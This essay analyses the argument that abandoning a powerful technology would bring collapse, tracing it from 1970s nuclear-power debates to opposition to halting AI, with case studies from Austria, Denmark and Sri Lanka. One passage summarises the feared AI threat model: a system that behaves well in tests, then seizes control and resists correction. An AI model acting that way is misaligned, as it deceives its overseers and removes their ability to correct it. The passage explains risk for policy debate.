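# The argument that giving up a powerful technology would bring collapse, and its use against halting advanced AI

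## What the argument claims

According to the hardship argument, giving up a powerful technology would cause so much hardship and violence that people should accept the technology's risks. Supporters of nuclear power relied on this argument in the 1970s, and philosophers who disputed it called one version the "lights-going-out" argument. Today people use it to oppose calls for governments to pause or ban the development of more capable AI systems.

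The British scientist James Lovelock (2004) made this argument about nuclear power in a newspaper article, *Nuclear power is the only green solution*. He wrote that global warming was the greatest danger civilisation had yet faced, that the world had to stop burning fossil fuels, and that wind, tide and water power could not replace them in time. He concluded that civilisation had to use nuclear energy, "the one safe, available, energy source", at once or suffer the consequences.

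In the AI example, the predicted collapse is financial. Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI and robots, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that interest on the US national debt had passed the military budget. He said the United States would certainly go bankrupt and "fail as a country" without AI and robots, because nothing else could produce enough growth to solve the debt problem. Fortune (2026) reported that he had made similar comments the previous November.

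### Four premises

Warming and public debt have little in common, but the reasoning about them does. Spelled out, the hardship argument has four premises:

1. Need: people already depend on the technology, or they need it to escape some danger.
2. Harm: going without it would bring hardship, violence or collapse.
3. No substitute: nothing else would do the job.
4. Comparison: that harm is worse than the harm the technology itself risks.

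Lovelock supplied all four. For No substitute, he allowed that renewables might become the main source of energy given 50 years or more, but he thought the world did not have that long. For Comparison, he argued that even if the critics were right about the dangers of reactors, those dangers would be insignificant next to lethal heat and drowned coastal cities.

Musk's case for No substitute rests on politics. When his interviewer asked why he had not directly tackled issues such as tariffs and permitting, Musk answered that he was not the president, and that even obvious waste had proved extremely hard to cut during his time at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was still making the point in October, when he said DOGE had shown that government cannot cut the deficit. A government can reduce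 debt by raising taxes or spending less, but Musk claims that politicians will not do so, a claim that can be tested against the record of legislatures. He did not offer a Comparison in the podcast exchange, since his remarks there about the debt did not weigh a bankrupt government against the dangers of AI.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If there is a substitute, people switch to it and avoid most of the harm. If Comparison fails, the hardship may be real but still worth bearing.

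### Impossible, wrong or imprudent

"We cannot give it up" can mean that giving the technology up is impossible, that it would be wrong, or that it would be imprudent. People often switch between these meanings within a sentence, though each needs its own evidence. Whether a ban is possible depends on what governments can monitor and enforce. Whether it would be wrong depends on who would suffer and what others owe them. Whether it would be imprudent depends on the odds and stakes for the people making the choice.

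If nobody could enforce a ban on advanced AI, that would not show that a working ban would do harm. It would weaken the Harm premise, since people who cannot give up a technology never have to live without it. The failed attempt might do damage, but that damage would come from trying to enforce the ban. Nor would the harm a ban did show that it was unenforceable, since a ban might cause great misery and still be quite easy to impose.

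The difference between an imprudent choice and a wrong one is harder to see. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. He concludes that people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe, because success could cure disease and ageing. His analysis takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. If all his assumptions are right, forgoing superintelligence is a bad bet for people alive today. It could still be the right thing to do if they have a duty not to gamble with the existence of future people. Nuclear power raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since one generation can use the electricity and leave the waste to its descendants.

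### Taking a technology away and declining to build it

The Need premise covers two different situations. Withdrawal means taking away a technology that people already use and depend on. Non-development means declining to build or spread one that is not yet in use.

Shutting down the reactors that supply a city causes an immediate, visible loss, whereas declining to build new ones leaves people as they were. Not developing a technology causes serious harm only if the technology would have averted some danger already on its way. A defender of the argument therefore has to forecast both the danger and the technology's ability to avert it. Lovelock and Musk both argue in this way. Lovelock wanted nuclear power to become the world's main source of energy, which it was not, and Musk is counting on robots and AI at a scale that does not yet exist. The hardship argument gets much of its force from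 the image of a city going dark, but that image shows the withdrawal of a technology people depend on, so it is poor evidence about technologies that nobody has come to rely on.

Proposals to stop AI development can involve some of each. A rule against training new frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, would leave existing models running. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarises their proposal, nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. People could lose services they use today, depending on how much computing power such a treaty removed.

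The Harm premise also needs to specify how long people would go without the technology. A pause temporarily stops the development of more capable AI, while a halt (or moratorium, or ban) has no fixed end. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A six-month pause delays the benefits of AI by roughly six months, but a halt could forfeit them altogether. In Musk's case, the harm depends on whether AI arrives before the money runs out, so a short pause would be ruinous only if the margin were equally short.

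### From recession to extinction

People who make the hardship argument predict outcomes that range from recession, the mildest, through hardship, political violence and collapse to extinction, the worst. A recession is a temporary fall in output. Hardship is a lasting loss of income, health or security. Political violence ranges from deadly riots to war. Collapse is the loss of the institutions, trade and industry that keep most people alive, though many would survive.

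Survivors of a collapse may rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a collapse from which societies recover from one in which they permanently lose the means to do so, and notes that a collapse can be very severe or very long without being permanent. Recovery also does not require bringing back today's institutions. Any estimate of permanent ruin therefore depends on both the chance of a collapse and the chance that survivors never recover from it.

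The steps between these outcomes differ in size. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts risks by severity and by scope, meaning how many people and generations they affect. A recession in one country is local and endurable. A genocide is local and crushing. An existential catastrophe is crushing for all or almost all future generations, because humanity either dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the first war's survivors could still have a billion years of history ahead of them.

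Parfit's comparison seems to count against the hardship argument when the technology itself could cause extinction, since a collapse with survivors would be much less bad. A defender could reply that Bostrom also counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies of it. He includes cases where humanity never recovers from collapse, collapses repeatedly, or levels off far below the greatest capabilities it could have. He lists superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could build, so a permanent ban might qualify, but a thirty-year ban would not unless it led to permanent stagnation.

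Musk's prediction about the debt shows how the argument goes wrong when someone moves up this ranking without arguing for each step. Federal debt stood at about $40.17 trillion on September 30, 2026, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Elon Musk* (2026), and annual interest had passed $1 trillion. The investor Ray Dalio, whom the article also cites, has warned of a debt "death spiral" in which the government borrows to pay interest on earlier borrowing. But Dalio does not expect the United States to default as a company would. It issues the world's leading reserve currency, so its central bank can step in, and the likely result is hardship from a dollar that buys less. Musk goes straight from bankruptcy to the failure of the country. To justify this, he would need to show that a weaker dollar would lead to something like mass violence, and that the violence would bring down the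 state. Even then, he would have shown only that one state would fail, however large, and not that civilisation would collapse.

Suppose, for illustration, that recession leads to hardship half the time, hardship to political violence half the time, and political violence to collapse half the time. A recession would then end in collapse one time in eight, so anyone who spoke of collapse as the result of a recession would be overstating the danger eightfold. A one-in-eight chance of collapse would still be a very strong reason to avoid the recession, but a defender of the hardship argument can fairly say so only after making a case for each of the three steps.

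The ranking also shows a difference between the nuclear and AI versions. Lovelock thought that climate change could destroy civilisation but would not kill everyone. He weighed this against reactor accidents and some additional cancers, so Comparison follows easily if a reader accepts his account of warming. In the AI version, Comparison is the hardest of the four premises to defend, because the worst outcome of superintelligence is extinction.

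### Rivals and enforcement

This argument often appears with two others, that a rival will build the technology anyway and that no ban can be enforced. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026) presents those two together as the standard reply to calls for a pause. According to that reply, even a feasible pause would not last, because the United States and China each fear falling behind. An opinion piece from a partisan American outlet, PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), makes all three arguments. It claims that a sudden stop would endanger a fragile world economy, since investors have put more than a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure. It also claims that stopping would do no good, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are almost as powerful, and that the United States is in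 a race with China.

These claims do not fully fit together. If people could keep using open models nearly as good as the best ones, they would still have AI, and the harm from losing the best models would be small. Investors and builders would still lose money, which is a reason to fear a recession rather than a collapse. The race with China is about who has the technology, and someone would have it either way.

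If every country obeyed a worldwide ban, the worries about rivals and enforcement would disappear. The hardship argument would remain, and would be at its strongest, because everyone would go without the technology.

### Background risk and transition risk

People who call for a halt fear that superintelligence could escape human control. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their goals, and they cannot reliably check what goals a trained system has. A system might behave well in tests and then pursue something else once it had more freedom. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so even a slightly wrong goal could lead a system to seize control and resist correction. If it were far more capable than its overseers, they might not get a second chance to correct it, and if it improved itself, they might have very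 little time to notice the problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that humanity could lose control in this way. It also cites an estimate by the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares regard doom as almost certain. Others expect developers to find and correct faults as systems improve, and put the risk far lower.

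To compare this danger with the danger of waiting, writers distinguish background risk from transition risk. Background risk, also called state risk, is the yearly chance of catastrophe while humanity stays as it is. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the example of asteroids. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war can also be a background risk for as long as countries keep the weapons. Transition risk, or step risk, is the one-off chance of catastrophe from a change such as building superintelligence. It does not generally grow with the time the change takes.

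Small background risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is *h* each year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At one in a thousand a year, this comes to about 9.5 percent over a century, close to the bottom of Hinton's range for AI. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a society that waits a century and then builds superintelligence faces both risks. Waiting improves its chances only if it uses the time to make the transition safer by enough to outweigh the added background risk. Building superintelligence early lowers the background risk only if the transition succeeds and the new systems help prevent disasters such as wars and pandemics.

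The size of the background risk is disputed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged it low relative to the transition risk from AI. In 2026 he writes that it seems likely to increase as other powerful technologies appear. He also rejects a common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will soon die without it. Much of the disease represents ordinary death, since about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and illness. These deaths are as final as any catastrophe for the people who die, but they don't threaten humanity's survival, because new generations replace the old. The patient in Bostrom's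 analogy represents each person now alive, so someone concerned mainly with the survival of the species would have to make the comparison using background risk alone.

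## The case for nuclear power in the 1970s

Lovelock was reviving an older case. In the 1970s the danger was a shortage of oil, whose price quadrupled in the autumn of 1973, and several eminent physicists argued that only nuclear fission could make up the shortfall. Their opponents were well organised. *Invitation to a Meeting with Professor Hans Bethe* (1975), a circular from the files of John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", expresses supporters' fear that the anti-nuclear movement would force some kind of moratorium. In 1976 seven American states held votes on restricting nuclear power.

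### Weinberg's bargain

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where engineers had developed several early types of reactor. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy" (Science, 1972), he wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered inexhaustible energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume. Even ordinary reactors would supply cheaper energy than fossil fuels and, with proper handling, would give off little except heat and traces of radioactivity. In exchange, society would have to watch over the reactors and their waste without a lapse, through institutions that lasted far longer than people were used to. Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making. In a sequel, Weinberg (1996) again described both the benefits and the long-term oversight they would require.

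The bargain implies slow hardship, rather than collapse, for a society that turns it down. Such a society would pay more for energy, put up with fumes from coal and oil, and keep using up fuels that must eventually run out.

Weinberg's opponents can also use his bargain to argue against nuclear power. If reactors are safe only while stable institutions look after them, then a war or revolution unrelated to energy is more dangerous in a country full of reactors. Someone who fears that society will collapse without fission has to consider that it might collapse anyway and leave nuclear waste behind.

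Weinberg also thought that giving up nuclear power was possible. Voters had rejected the state moratorium proposals by about two to one, but in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* he took little comfort from this, because he doubted that a main source of energy could survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it. He considered the gradual disappearance of nuclear energy as one possible future.

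### What Bethe and Hoyle expected

Hans Bethe, who had won a Nobel Prize for explaining the nuclear reactions that power the stars, argued in Scientific American that the United States urgently needed nuclear power (*The Necessity of Fission Power*, 1976). The country used about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy in 1973. Without new policies, Bethe wrote, its oil imports would rise from 12 quads a year to more than 60 by 2000. At then-current prices, those imports would cost $120 billion, compared with $28 billion in 1974, and he could hardly imagine what exports would pay for them.

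Bethe thought the danger was greater abroad. Japan and most of Western Europe had little or no oil of their own, and he called the matter one of life and death for them. He argued that if Americans bought more oil on the world market, the price would rise and those economies would decline. They would then buy fewer American goods, leaving the United States less able to pay for its own imports. He concluded that a lack of energy meant unemployment and decline, if not something worse.

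His case for No substitute went through the alternatives one by one:

- Coal was abundant in the United States, and he wanted much more of it, but he did not think it could replace everything.
- Fusion might produce a prototype commercial reactor around 2000 and a few percent of the country's energy by 2020.
- Solar heating in a third of all homes would meet slightly less than 2 percent of national demand.
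- Solar power stations would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt of average output, five times as much as nuclear ones.
- Wind, tides, farm waste and geothermal heat could each make only a minor contribution.

Conservation could bring American energy use in 2000 down from a projected 166 quads to 120. Bethe also wanted this reduction, but *Leading Physicist Recommends Coal and Nuclear Power* (Guccione, 1975) reports lectures in which he called it "an illusion" to think that conservation alone would be enough.

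To compare the risks of nuclear power with other risks, Bethe relied on a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study estimated the chance of a large release of radioactivity at one in 100,000 for each year that a reactor runs. A worse accident, one-tenth as likely, might cause about 5,000 deaths from cancer over 30 years, in a country where other cancers killed more than 300,000 people every year. Coal was at least ten times as harmful to health for the same amount of electricity, even if filters removed most of its pollution. The only objection he considered really serious was that reactors could help more countries build nuclear weapons. He replied that an American halt would not prevent this, since Europe and Japan would go on building and selling reactors.

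Rasmussen's estimate of the accident rate was too low. The world's reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, with two very large radioactive releases, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is roughly ten times his rate, although he was studying American designs, which had strong containment buildings that Chernobyl's reactor lacked. The estimate of the damage held up better. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, which is close to Bethe's figure for a very bad accident.

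The British astronomer Fred Hoyle went much further than Bethe. His short book *Energy or Extinction?* (1977) presented nuclear energy as the only alternative to the end of industrial civilisation, arguing that fossil fuels would run out and renewable sources could not replace them. This is the most extreme form of the hardship argument, and the book's title claims more than a fuel shortage could cause. About a billion people were alive around 1800, before most of the world had industrialised. Even if the loss of fossil fuels had reduced the 1977 population of more than four billion to that level, the worst disaster in history would have left about a billion survivors. Bethe's article also suggests that Hoyle was wrong about the timing, because it described American coal as plentiful, although oil might run short within decades.

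### A parcel on a crowded bus

Two Australian philosophers, Richard and Val Routley, gave the fullest reply in "Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future", published in the journal *Inquiry* in 1978. They ask the reader to imagine a crowded bus on a very long journey. Early on, someone sends a parcel to a distant destination, with a poisonous, explosive gas inside a thin container. The sender knows the container may not last the whole way. It will certainly break if the bus has an accident or a passenger tampers with the parcel. Lancaster University's course notes *Obligations to future generations* call this the "bomb on the bus" example.

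The sender argues that the gas may never escape, and that it is a by-product of something the world needs. He adds that if his company fails, his workers will lose their jobs and the poor of the town will suffer most. The Routleys expect readers to reject these excuses, even if they are all true. People may not escape their own difficulties by passing serious risks to others who have no part in them, especially when the difficulties come from how they have chosen to live.

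The Routleys argue that nuclear waste has the same moral features. The people who use the electricity get the benefit, while later generations get the risk and can neither consent nor refuse. Much of the paper deals with attempts to deny that people have such duties to the distant future. One argument is that nobody knows who future people will be or what they will want. The Routleys answer that the sender does not know the passengers' names either, but can still expect the poison to hurt them.

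The weakest part of the analogy is the container, because by making it thin the Routleys assume much of what they need to prove. Bethe described waste that engineers would melt into glass, seal in steel and bury in salt that had lain undisturbed for millions of years. He also pointed to a deposit in Gabon where natural nuclear reactions took place about 1.8 billion years ago and the plutonium they produced barely moved before it decayed. If the parcel were that secure, sending it might be no worse than many risks people ordinarily impose on one another.

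Thomas Cochran, a physicist who wrote a chapter in MacLean and Brown's *Energy and the Future* (1983), proposed storing nuclear waste securely enough that it would pose no more danger to future people than the uranium ore would have if nobody had mined it. By a crude measure, waste takes about 10,000 years to become comparable in toxicity to the original ore, so it needs the strongest protection early on. Cochran's rule would allow nuclear power if engineers could meet it, while the Routleys' conclusion would not. But like the Routleys, he refused to treat the wealth that nuclear power might pass on to later generations as offsetting its hazards.

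The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in the same volume. The passengers on the bus are the same people whether or not the sender posts his parcel, but over a century or two a national energy policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. If a leak later harms someone who would never have existed under the safer policy, and whose life is still worth living, it's hard to say that the choice made that person worse off. Parfit still thought the risky policy was wrong, for some reason that does not depend on making particular people worse off. His view is compatible with the Routleys' conclusion but rules out the simplest explanation of it.

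### Poverty and the lights going out

The Routleys accept that one duty can sometimes override another, so they consider two arguments that nuclear power, despite its risks, is needed to fulfil a more urgent duty.

The first, which the Routleys call the Poverty argument, appeals to the needs of poor people alive now. *The energy crisis and nuclear power*, an essay from about the time of the 1991 Gulf War, puts it plainly, saying that hundreds of millions of people live in terrible poverty because they lack energy. The Routleys reply that reactors are a poor way to help them. Reactors need a great deal of capital, few workers and a large electricity grid, so most of the benefit goes to rich countries and to industry. Rich countries also cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the poor if the sender of the parcel cannot excuse himself by pointing to the poor of his town.

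Their point about who benefits is only partly right. A rich country that builds reactors buys less oil, which, by Bethe's account of the world market, holds down the price poor countries pay. Some countries that were still fairly poor also wanted their own reactors. South Korea, short of oil and coal, was building them in the 1970s.

The Lights-going-out argument is based on the interests of future people. According to this argument, the present generation ought to pass on its valuable institutions and culture, which depend on a wealthy society that uses a lot of energy, and such a society will fail without nuclear power. Future people would therefore lose more from a halt to nuclear power than from its waste.

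The Routleys object that the argument assumes industrial society must either continue unchanged or collapse. Such societies had reorganised their industries and cut civilian consumption during two world wars without collapsing. The argument also assumes that whatever is worth passing on needs a high and growing supply of energy, though people had art, science and political freedom when they used far less. And if industrial society could not reduce its energy use, it would go on using up resources until its descendants lacked the things on which, according to the argument, civilisation depends.

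The wartime example is weaker evidence than the Routleys want. People put up with rationing partly because they expected it to end, and they might resist a permanent limit on energy much more. But defenders of the argument have to show that a cut would bring down society, so the Routleys do not have to show that it would be painless. Kheraj, a Canadian historian, says his field has done little to help people judge such claims. He writes that energy historians mostly describe ever-growing consumption, dwell on visions of poverty, and rarely describe a plausible future with less energy.

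The larger problem for the Routleys is that their rule against passing serious risks to uninvolved people rules out a large switch to coal as well as nuclear power. Carbon dioxide from a coal-fired power station stays in the atmosphere for centuries and warms the climate for people who had no say in the matter. The Routleys could accept ruling out both, because they favoured using less energy and getting more of it from renewable sources, but then their case depends on those sources being able to meet the remaining demand.

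### Lovins's other path

Amory Lovins, an American physicist working for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, argued in 1976 that they could. In his Foreign Affairs article "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", he compared two paths. On the "hard" path, the United States would build large coal and nuclear power stations to meet rapidly growing demand. On the "soft" path, it would use energy much more efficiently, shift gradually to small renewable sources, and burn fossil fuels more cleanly during the transition.

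Lovins asked what people wanted energy for. Most of it went to heating buildings, running industrial processes and moving vehicles, and only about 8 percent of the energy people used had to be electricity. A power station loses about two-thirds of its heat in making electricity, so it made little sense to build one to warm a house that needed insulation. Forecasts that extended past growth in demand would show a huge gap in supply, but much of it would disappear if people could get the same warmth and transport from less fuel. A writer in The Spectator (1976) also distrusted such forecasts, complaining that energy businesses treated the "energy gap" as a conclusive argument although economists could not reliably predict the future.

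The energy economist Charles Komanoff attacked the Need premise in The New York Review of Books. Reactors supplied 13 percent of American electricity, and electricity made up about 30 percent of the energy supply, so nuclear power provided slightly less than 4 percent of the country's energy. Komanoff also cited a study by the economist Vince Taylor, who expected nuclear power to provide at most 10 to 15 percent of the advanced countries' energy by 2000. The actual figure for the rich countries of the OECD was about 11 percent.

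Losing a small share of the energy supply can still matter. In 1973 Arab producers withheld oil equal to about 7 percent of world output, and a deep recession followed. Judging by Komanoff's figures, a society would be unlikely to collapse for lack of reactors, but it could still suffer the unemployment that Bethe feared.

In 2000 the United States used about 99 quads of energy, far below the 166 that Bethe had quoted and below even his conservation figure of 120. The total was close to that of Lovins's soft path, even though the economy had roughly doubled since the mid-1970s. But Lovins had expected soft technologies to provide about a third of the supply by then, and renewable sources provided about 6 percent, mostly from large dams and wood. Bethe had been right that wind and solar power would contribute very little before the end of the century. But he had overestimated demand, which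 undermined his case because lower demand left a much smaller gap to fill. Fossil fuels filled most of that gap.

### A pump that nobody will switch off

All these writers assumed that people could decide against nuclear power if the arguments were good enough. Isaac Asimov's novel *The Gods Themselves*, published in the same year as Weinberg's paper, is about what might happen if they could not. Scientists discover a way to exchange matter with a parallel universe whose physical laws are slightly different. The resulting Electron Pump supplies the whole world with free, clean energy. A physicist named Lamont works out that the exchange is slowly strengthening the force that holds atomic nuclei together, which will speed up fusion in the Sun until it explodes.

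Lamont cannot persuade anyone to stop the Pump. Its celebrated inventor protects his reputation, and a senator tells Lamont that the public wants comfort and will not thank anyone who takes it away. Another scientist, working on the Moon, then finds a third universe whose laws differ in the opposite direction. Drawing energy from it too cancels the Pump's effect on the Sun, so people can safely keep their free energy.

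More expensive energy is plainly better than an exploding Sun, so Comparison fails completely. The people in the story still will not give up the Pump, and their refusal affects where someone like Lamont should put his effort. If there is no chance that they will give it up, he does better to look for a countermeasure.

The value of that advice depends on the chance of finding one in time, and Asimov could simply decide that his characters would. He also had everyone relying on the Pump by the time the dispute begins, so his characters must decide whether to give it up. But several countries faced the easier choice of whether to start using nuclear power.

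### Austria and Denmark without reactors

In November 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. The Tanner Lectures on Human Values cite the vote as a sign of how far attitudes to technology had changed, since the plant was already built and fuelled. Turnout was 64 percent, and 50.5 percent of voters said no. Parliament then banned generating electricity by fission, and the plant never ran. Austria lost the money it had spent on construction, but nobody had yet come to depend on the plant's electricity.

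Austria still had enough electricity without the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. Rivers already supplied around two-thirds of its electricity, and the country added more hydropower, burned gas and coal, and traded electricity with its neighbours, some of which had reactors. Utilities also built a large coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, and connected it to power lines meant for the nuclear plant. Hydropower also faced opposition, and in 1984 thousands of protesters occupied a wetland forest at Hainburg and stopped a new dam on the Danube. Austria closed its last coal-fired power station in 2020.

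Zwentendorf had a capacity of about 700 megawatts. Running at 60 percent of that on average, which Bethe considered acceptable, it would have generated about 3.7 terawatt-hours a year. Generating the same amount from coal releases more than 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In a 2007 study in The Lancet, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. At that rate, generating all of this electricity from coal would have killed roughly 90 people a year. The real number was probably much lower, because Dürnrohr had modern filters and coal replaced only part of the missing electricity.

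Denmark had no dams to rely on for electricity. In March 1985 its parliament decided to leave nuclear power out of the country's energy plans. By then, utilities had already switched most of their power stations from oil to coal. In 1990 coal produced about 90 percent of Danish electricity, roughly 24 terawatt-hours. By the same estimates, this released more than 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and caused about 600 deaths that year, some of them in neighbouring countries. Reactors could not have replaced all that coal by 1990 even if parliament had voted for them in 1985, but an earlier programme could have replaced much of it.

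The economic decline that Bethe expected did not happen. Denmark's total energy use stayed roughly level from 1980 into the 2010s while its economy grew by well over half. The government taxed energy heavily, tightened building standards, and piped waste heat from power stations into homes. Denmark was also lucky to find more oil and gas in the North Sea than Bethe had foreseen.

Petr Beckmann, an electrical engineer who supported nuclear power, came closer to predicting the actual harm of giving it up. In *The Health Hazards of Not Going Nuclear* (1976), he accused campaigners of crusading, knowingly or not, for more deaths from mining accidents, lung disease and air pollution. Australia, which has never built a nuclear power station, gives his point some support. A scientist who grew up in New South Wales recalls in Griffith Review's *A long half-life* (2021) that most electricity there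 came from coal, miners were often killed or injured, and the pollution was plain to see. He favoured nuclear power for these reasons until an official inquiry into uranium mining changed his mind in 1976. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has since compared the anti-nuclear protests with calls for caution about AI.

Austria and Denmark count against the claim that an industrial society must build reactors or decline. They avoided hardship by burning fossil fuels at first, which caused pollution and carbon emissions. Their experience does not show what would have happened if every country had refused nuclear power, because both are small and could buy electricity from neighbours, and other countries' reactors left more fossil fuel on the market for them. Germany and Japan faced a different problem when they later closed reactors that were already running.

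Wind and solar power eventually gave Denmark a cleaner substitute, supplying about half of its electricity by 2020, 35 years after parliament's decision. Oil and gas still provided much of the energy for transport and industry. Lovelock had said that renewables might need 50 years or more to become the main source of energy, and Denmark's energy use as a whole is so far consistent with that estimate.

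## Withdrawing a technology that people already depend on

Austria could leave a finished reactor idle because no household or factory depended on its electricity yet. Once people depend on a technology, they buy equipment that works only with it, stop teaching the skills it replaced and set up institutions to run it. After a generation or two, they can't simply return to the earlier way of living, because its tools and knowledge are gone and the population may have grown too large for it to support.

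Nitrogen fertiliser is the clearest example. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most of them cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air. Farmers used to supply it with manure and with crops such as beans and clover, whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen. In the nineteenth century they also used guano and nitrate from South America. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had a factory producing it on a large scale. About 1.8 billion people were alive then, compared with more than 8 billion today.

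Published estimates of how many people synthetic nitrogen fertilizer feeds are fairly close, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed*. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, estimated that it fed about 40 percent of humanity around 2000. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48 percent in 2008. Our World in Data assumes the share has stayed the same since, which is consistent with a later estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019. Today, 48 percent would be about 4 billion people.

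Without fertiliser, today's farms would leave roughly 4 billion people unfed if diets stayed the same. This is not a forecast of deaths, because people would adapt. They would change their diets, since about a third of the world's grain now goes to animals, and farmers would plant more beans and clover. But those changes would take years, and a harvest can fail in one season. Even if adaptation saved nine in ten of those 4 billion, the famine would be far larger than any in history.

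### When one part stops

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner called this kind of vulnerability "apraxia", a medical term for being unable to make purposeful movements even though the muscles still work. In a large technical system, the failure of one essential part can stop all the others, even when nothing is wrong with them.

As the International Water Management Institute (IWMI) explains, scientists bred Sri Lanka's high-yield rice varieties expecting farmers to use large amounts of chemical fertiliser. A farmer who loses the fertiliser still has land, water and seed, but the seed does badly without it.

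Winner wanted people to learn what they depended on before it broke down. He proposed "epistemological Luddism", which meant deliberately disconnecting a technology for a while and studying what happened. Governments have since unintentionally run a few such experiments.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why societies so often reach this position. According to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

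Sri Lanka's fertiliser policy followed that course. In 1962 the government began subsidising fertiliser for rice to encourage farmers to switch from traditional varieties to high-yielding ones. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025) write in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* that the subsidy became customary for every government, although it strained the budget and encouraged farmers to overuse fertiliser. An economic crisis ended the subsidy in 1990, but it returned within five years. By 2021 the country imported more than 95 percent of its fertiliser, and subsidies covered 78 percent of the cost.

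### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

On April 22, 2021, Sri Lankan President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides, which took legal effect two weeks later. The official purpose was to protect public health, above all from a kidney disease of unknown cause that was common in some farming districts. The government was also running out of foreign currency and spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser imports and subsidies. The previous September, its agriculture minister had been planning to gradually increase organic fertiliser over three years.

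Economists have studied the ban closely because nationwide shortages of a single input are rare. In *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (2026), Devaki Ghose, Eduardo Fraga and Ana Fernandes report that fertiliser imports fell by more than 99 percent within four months. Organic fertiliser never made up more than 4 percent of the total. Using satellite images and weather records, they estimate that rice yields in the main season fell by about 25 percent for reasons other than weather. The harvest fell by almost 40 percent, to 1.93 million tonnes, according to S&P Global (2022). Ted Nordhaus and Saloni Shah reported in *Foreign Policy* that rice prices had risen by about 50 percent by March 2022.

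Compost could not fill the gap because it contains too little nitrogen. Drechsel and colleagues estimate that Sri Lanka's rice needs up to 89,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, or around 80 kilograms per hectare. A farmer can supply that hectare with about 175 kilograms of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, but would need more than five tonnes of municipal compost, which is about 1.5 percent nitrogen. The crop could not use all of the compost's nitrogen in its first season. The government turned to imports, but it rejected 99,000 tonnes of seaweed compost from China over microbial contamination. Drechsel and colleagues tested several scenarios for domestic supply, including a gradual transition, and none gave the rice and plantation crops enough nitrogen.

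The government lifted the ban on November 24, 2021, after about seven months. Mongabay's *How Sri Lanka's forced organic transition crippled its tea industry* (2022) reports that the price of fertiliser had risen by more than 25 percent by then. Prices rose further after Russia invaded Ukraine, and importers could not get the bank guarantees they needed to buy abroad. Supplies did not improve until 2023.

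The ban was also a poor way to save foreign currency. *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (2026), the slides for the same research, puts the lost farm exports at 48 percent of what the country saved on imports. Drechsel and colleagues calculate that buying enough rice abroad to close the gap costs more foreign currency than buying chemical fertiliser.

Ghose and colleagues estimated the total harm using a model of the economy with 25 districts, in which wages, crop prices and jobs adjust to the shortage. They estimate that people lost, on average, the equivalent of 7.3 percent of their income. Farmers lost 19.5 percent because their income came from land that produced less, while workers who could move to other industries lost 0.7 percent.

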